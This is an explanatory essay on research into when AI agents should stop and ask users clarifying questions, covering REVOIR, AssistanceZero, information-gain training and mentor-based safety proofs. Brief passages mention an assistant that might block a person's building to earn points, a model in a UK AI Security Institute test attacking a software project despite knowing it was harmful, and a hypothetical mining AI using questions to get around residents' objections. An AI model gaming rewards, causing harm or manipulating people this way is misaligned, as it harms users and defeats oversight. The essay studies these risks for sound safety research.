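In the tests by Su and Cardie and by Wen and colleagues, models seldom asked. In Anthropic's study, Claude asked fairly readily, and more often when the work was hard. Part of the difference comes from the setting. A factual question usually calls for one reply, whereas a coding session is a long exchange with a person who is often available to answer. LHAW suggests that the setting matters, since agents with a tool for asking often used it. The models also differ, and Anthropic had trained Claude to ask.

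The studies also measure different things. In a controlled test, researchers know what information is missing and can count the times a model should have asked but didn't. Anthropic could count the questions Claude asked, but not the assumptions it made silently.

An agent can therefore ask more questions on harder tasks while asking about a smaller share of the missing details. Suppose 10 of every 100 simple tasks lack an important detail, and the agent asks about two of them. Suppose 50 of every 100 hard tasks lack one, and it asks about five. The agent asks two and a half times as often on the hard tasks, but the share of missing details it asks about falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Anthropic's figures neither show that this happened with Claude nor rule it out.

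The tests have the opposite weakness. They probably contain more serious gaps than ordinary requests do, because their designers choose which details to remove and often pick ones that matter. A model that assumes too much in a test might do well enough for most users, because the details they leave out are easier to guess. Simulated users are also unlike real ones, who get bored, reply vaguely and sometimes don't know the answer.

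The newest proprietary models in these tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Later models became better at stopping in some families and worse in others, so it is hard to guess whether these successors are better or worse at it.

### Is a missing detail like a question about values?

Most of these studies test whether an agent will find out a file name, a date or the colour of a block. Working out what people value also requires an agent to notice that its best guess may not fit the person. An agent that chooses the time period for a research query without asking is relying on that guess, just as it would be if it decided which relief fund should get Alice's money without asking her. The failures in these tests are therefore some evidence that models would also assume too much about values.

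But the resemblance is limited, because a missing file name has a right answer that the user can give in a few words, and the simulated user in LHAW already had it. Alice may have no settled view about how to weigh one country's needs against another's, so a question might leave her as unsure as the model. Other people's views may also matter, and an agent could check every detail with its user without considering the neighbours who have to live with the result.

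Models could also be better at noticing moral questions than at noticing missing details, since developers give moral questions special attention in training. The studies of missing details don't test this. Wen and colleagues found that removing a user's preferences usually harmed reports less than removing a time limit or a technical term. But those preferences were about things like the format of the answer and which products to compare, so the result is weak evidence about values.

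The coding data has a similar limit. Of Claude's recorded stops, those that offer a choice between approaches come closest to asking about preferences, but most of these choices are probably about how to write a program. Anthropic found in a later study that people decide what to build and the agent decides how, so the user has usually settled the purpose before the agent starts.

Researchers may also overlook missing details that involve values because of how they decide whether a detail matters. LHAW calls a missing detail harmless if agents reliably complete the task without it. Suppose Alice asks an agent to find a supplier for her café but doesn't mention that she cares how the supplier treats its workers. If every run picks the cheapest supplier and passes every check on price and delivery, the test would classify the missing detail as harmless.

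## Can an AI be built to check before it acts?

An agent choosing a supplier for Alice's café could guess that she might care about working conditions, and could calculate that one short question would settle it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that makes a language model go through this calculation explicitly. They treat the conversation as an assistance game, in which only the user knows the goal at the start. The method needs no extra training. At each turn:

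1. The model lists several things the user might mean (five, in the question-answering tests).
2. It scores each guess for how well it fits the conversation so far, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It drafts some possible questions. For each one, it simulates the answer the user would give under each guess, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would then be.
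4. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply.
5. If the best question comes out ahead of acting immediately, it asks that question. Otherwise it acts.

This method also calculates the value of information, with a language model supplying every number. In the question-answering tests, users set the penalty for long messages by saying how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and beyond it the penalty grows with length. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, the method counts the likely correction as part of the value of acting.

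### The most informative question may not be the most useful

Many earlier methods choose the question that most reduces the assistant's uncertainty. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to order a cake for a party. The assistant thinks she is equally likely to want any of four icing colours, and the wrong colour would make the cake worth 1 unit less to her. It also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a guest is allergic to nuts. An almond cake is worth 4 units more to her than a plain sponge if nobody is allergic, but 60 units less if somebody is.

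The answer about colour carries 2 bits of information and the one about the allergy only 0.47, so an assistant that minimises uncertainty would ask about colour first. But knowing the colour would gain Alice only 0.75 units on average. Without asking about the allergy, the assistant should order the sponge, because the almond cake would be worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 60 = −2.4 units on average relative to the sponge. If it asks, it can order the almond cake whenever nobody is allergic, which gains 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units on average. If each question makes Alice 1 unit worse off, the assistant should ask about the allergy and guess the colour.

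### How well REVOIR works

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. A simulated user knew the intended meaning, and a language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on reducing uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR improved accuracy modestly. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.49 when it answered without asking. With REVOIR, it scored at most 0.55 when its first answer was final and 0.57 when users could correct it. The model scored only 0.62 when it could see the correct answer and only had to rephrase it, so there was little room to improve.

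REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, since an answer that is easy to correct gives the assistant less reason to ask first. With the highest word limit, Llama-3.1-8B asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When users could send corrections, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections. A version of the method based only on the reduction in uncertainty still asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections.

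In one case, asking didn't help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any of the methods that asked questions, as long as it did more than minimal reasoning. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions, and the grader did not penalise long answers. Listing the possibilities is reasonable for a trivia question, but an agent asked to book a hotel can't book every one the user might have meant.

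The second test used cooking tasks in a simulated household with more than 230 objects. A user might ask for an omelette and have unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The main comparison was with a model fine-tuned to ask questions by learning from a teacher that could see the user's preferences. That model satisfied 44 per cent of those preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent and asked about a fifth as many questions.

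Those figures depend on giving REVOIR the profiles of some example users in its prompt. The higher one is for users whose own profiles were among the examples, so 56 per cent is the better guide to how well it would serve someone new. Without examples, it satisfied 50 to 52 per cent. The rival also ignored the burden of asking a question, which probably explains part of the difference in how many questions the two asked. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, while the rival could ask as it went along.

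### More reasoning, fewer questions

More time to think does not seem to be enough for a model to work out when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it decide whether to ask or answer. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. The extra reasoning seemed to go into writing a better answer to the question as the model had understood it, rather than considering whether to check that understanding.

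These were the smaller models in their families and the questions were factual, so the finding may not hold for large agents on long tasks. In Anthropic's coding data, Claude stopped to ask more often when the work was complex. But the finding suggests that developers can't rely on general reasoning ability to produce this habit.

### What REVOIR leaves out

The method looks only one step ahead, valuing each question as if the assistant will act as soon as it hears the answer. Suppose Alice wants to meet a friend at a restaurant halfway between their homes. Knowing only one address may not improve the choice of restaurant, so the method could assign no value to asking for either one, even though the assistant could find the halfway point by asking for both.

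It also depends on what the model includes in its guesses. If none of them mentions how a supplier treats workers, a question about working conditions will appear to have no value unless something Alice says brings the subject up. The same language model proposes the guesses, weights them, simulates the replies and scores the results, so a blind spot in the model could affect every step.

All the users in both tests were simulated. To check the simulation, a small group of people read some of the question-answering conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was harder to please, and people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. The researchers also tried a simulated user who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR mostly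 kept its lead, although its model of the user did not allow for such replies.

### Learning to help by playing the game

REVOIR's designers wrote the procedure for deciding when to ask. *AssistanceZero* instead has an assistant learn how to help by playing an assistance game many times. The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house together from a plan that only the person can see. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

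A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. An assistant that does not know the plan usually places blocks in the wrong spot. Early in training, it mainly learned that building loses points, so it ended up doing almost nothing. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could earn the points itself.

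They separated working out the person's plan from deciding what to do. They extended AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, with a network that also predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action. For example, it can start digging inside an outline the person has marked, before it has any information about the roof.

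The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models in which people pursue the goal rationally, apart from some randomness, predicted real actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. These results support the earlier warning about misspecification, since an inaccurate model of people led to poor help even when the goal was simply to build a house.

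The researchers then compared the assistant with two others. One predicted what the person would do next, like code autocomplete, and the other had further training in imitating an expert human helper. Sixteen people tried three kinds of helper and rated each out of 5.

| Helper | Share of the house it built (simulated partner) | Blocks the simulated partner placed or removed | Rating from real people |
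|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete-style | 2.3% | 240 | not tested |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

Real people also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. After it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

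The experiment didn't compare the assistance game with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, so it doesn't show that the assistance game works better. The researchers thought the usual method would be hard to apply to a task of thousands of small moves. The assistant also learned by watching and never asked anything in words. Its mistakes were easy to fix, since removing a wrong block takes only a moment.

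The researchers outline how a language model could play such a game. A second model would act as a user with a hidden task, and a third would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. But somebody has to write those tasks for training, which is easy for a house or for code that must pass certain tests, and much harder for what Alice wants from her life.

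### Training a model to ask

Several methods already train language models to ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that earlier methods, including STaR-GATE (2024) and CollabLLM (2025), reward a model for the quality of its later responses in the conversation. The model is therefore rewarded for a question only if it leads to a better response, which avoids the weakness of training on raters' opinions of one reply at a time. However, these methods typically treat the burden of answering a question as fixed, so they don't adapt to a user in a hurry. STaR-GATE also treats the assistant's answer as the end of the conversation, which leaves no room for corrections.

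Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model to watch an agent handle customer service tasks and step in with a question when needed. Its reward for a question is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

G is a description of what the customer really wants, L is the length of that description, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and the answer. The reward measures how much the exchange raised the probability the model assigns to the true goal. Before division by L, an exchange that raises the probability from 10 to 40 per cent scores about 1.4, and one that lowers it from 10 to 8 per cent scores about −0.2. Staying silent scores 0, so the model learns not to ask pointless questions.

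Across five agents, this training raised the average share of tasks completed from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23 per cent. In tests with one agent, rewarding questions that another model judged well written cut success on airline tasks to 8 per cent, from 14.3 per cent with no questions.

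The formula rewards information about any part of the goal, regardless of how much that part matters. For the party cake, it would on average reward the question about icing more than the one about nuts. The training also requires knowing what each customer actually wanted. Deng and colleagues accept that real users would give noisier answers than the simulated ones.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, changes only the agent's instructions. An agent shopping for a shirt might be unsure because many shirts match the description, or because the user never mentioned a size. These situations call for different responses, but an agent that reports a single level of confidence can't distinguish between them. Matsnev therefore has the agent report its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about the request. If its uncertainty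 about the request reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent must ask the user for clarification.

Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half of them. The test used an F1 score, which is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete tasks and few of the complete ones. On the household tasks, the average score across five models was 73 per cent higher than with a single confidence rating. But the results varied a lot. GPT-5.1 asked about 48 per cent of the incomplete household tasks but only about 11 per cent of the incomplete shopping tasks.

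The extra self-assessment also seemed to distract the agents. Their average success rate across all the tests fell from 28.6 to 27 per cent, and some spent most of their reasoning debating whether the request was complete. GPT-5.1 remained overconfident about its actions with every method Matsnev tried.

### Proofs that asking can prevent disaster

Experiments like these can show that a method helps on average, but some mistakes are permanent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask when an agent can be sure of avoiding permanent mistakes. In each round, their agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's goal is to maximise the chance of getting through every round without a disaster. This is demanding because an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per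 cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

Most learning algorithms try everything and see what works, which is no use if trying the wrong thing once is fatal. The agent therefore has to learn from what the mentor did in similar situations. The proof assumes that it can:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K · distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding disaster by taking action a in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do there, and K is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one.

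Under this assumption, any agent that asks less and less often is still almost certain to cause a disaster in the worst case, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. The agent can avoid this only if the mentor's behaviour also follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. It can then get arbitrarily close to the mentor's level of safety while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

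*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to do a job well. The algorithm records every situation in which the mentor gave advice. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. It also asks now and then in familiar situations, to keep improving its estimate of the mentor's rule. Over time its average performance approaches the mentor's, even though some errors can never be undone.

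An agent that asks questions less and less often can still ask very often. The bound on the number of questions over T rounds grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million rounds would be about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. Real situations have many dimensions, but Plaut and colleagues think that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

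The 2025 guarantee rests on several other assumptions:

- A mentor is always available.
- The agent can see everything relevant about its situation.
- It can measure exactly how similar two situations are.
- It knows which family of rules the mentor's behaviour belongs to.

The assumption about similarity may be the hardest to meet, because it requires a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The robot that had no concept of noise would see no difference between a house with a sleeping baby and an empty house, so it would have no reason to ask.

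### Making novelty unattractive

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a related guarantee for a very capable agent by giving it a prior that allows for a huge loss, −L, even though its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain, and it believes that anything new might bring the loss.

Suppose L is 100 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.9 if it continues as before. A new scheme might at best raise this to 1. If the agent thinks the scheme has a probability q of bringing the huge loss, the scheme's expected value is 1 − 101q, so the agent rejects it once q exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Unlike the confident Rob, this agent is built to believe that a mistake could do far more harm than a success would do good.

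A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward drops below a set level. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent will not cause any kind of event that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has already caused one of that kind.

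The proofs assume that the agent's prior gives some probability to the way the world really works, and the agent is safe only if its mentors are. The agent is an idealisation based on AIXI, a theoretical learner that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, which no real computer could do. The guarantee is also weaker for harms that are hard to describe. A program can easily recognise that a log file is gone, but it may struggle to recognise that someone has been talked into something they will regret.

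### The people who have to answer

Asking more questions doesn't always improve an agent's work. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions agents could ask. Average success rose from about 15 per cent with no questions to over 21 per cent with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased. They suggest that long exchanges about minor details distract an agent from the task.

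People also get tired of answering, and may start to approve requests without reading them. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. But experienced Claude Code users approve actions one by one less often than new users do, which suggests that many people don't think constant checking is worth their time.

If Alice approves a request without thinking about it, Rob learns nothing about what she wants. For the unsure Rob, booking her hotel immediately was worth 10 on average and asking first was worth 18, before counting her time. Suppose she reads a share r of his requests and approves the rest automatically. Asking is then worth 10 + 8r. If we subtract 3 for the time and patience each request takes, asking is worse than booking immediately when she reads fewer than 37.5 per cent of them. A Rob who assumed she read everything would keep asking, and would treat each automatic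 approval as evidence of what she wants.

The mentors in the proofs instead show what they would do. This is harder to do mindlessly than clicking "approve", but it takes more effort, so it would suit only systems that rarely need help.

### Asking and then acting on the answer

A system that asks may still not do what the person wants. In the household test, an assistant that always asked satisfied only about half of the user's preferences, because it either asked about the wrong things or failed to use the answers. In one of the customer service tests, an agent succeeded in only 18 per cent of tasks even when it received the complete request at the start. With an incomplete request and the trained questioner's help, it succeeded in 17.8 per cent, so the questions had supplied nearly everything the agent could use.

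Those are failures of skill. But the model in the UK AI Security Institute's test attacked a software project even though it could say that doing so was harmful, and it isn't clear that a method for asking better questions would have stopped it. REVOIR measures the value of a question by how well the assistant can then serve the user. An agent with a different aim that used the same procedure would measure the value by that aim instead. The mining AI could use it to choose which questions to ask the residents, and then use their answers to get around their objections.

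The tests of REVOIR score what the assistant did in the end, so they show that it used at least some of the answers. But a cooking task gives a model no reason to ignore the answers. A stronger test would have the user's answer rule out the easiest way to finish the task, and would check whether the agent then avoided doing it that way.

### If the AI is more capable than its users

REVOIR's main idea doesn't depend on the user being cleverer than the assistant, because Alice will still know more than any machine about some of what she wants. A better model could also think of more possible meanings and predict her answers more accurately. But it may be more confident too, and the method stops asking when the model estimates that a question isn't worth the trouble, with no outside check on that estimate.

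AssistanceZero's results are harder to extend, because the people in the experiment could see the plan and recognise a misplaced block. A person supervising a system that designs drugs or writes millions of lines of code might not notice an equivalent mistake, and so would not make the correction the assistant needs to learn from. The information-gain method has a similar problem during training, since somebody has to know the true goal to calculate the reward.

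The guarantees from Plaut and colleagues apply only where the mentor knows what to do. Their agent does nearly as well as its mentor, so it can copy a disastrous choice that the mentor would make in an unfamiliar situation. A system much more capable than its mentor could also get into situations that no person has faced, where the mentor's advice would be little better than a guess.

Ebtekar and Cohen ask less of the mentor, which makes their result the most promising of these for very capable systems. The mentor only needs to know a safe alternative, and doesn't have to understand the agent's plan or recognise every dangerous action. The agent can still outperform its mentors in familiar situations. But the restriction on new actions applies to good ones as well as bad ones. If the agent worked out a treatment that no doctor had ever tried, it might have to wait for a mentor to try it first.
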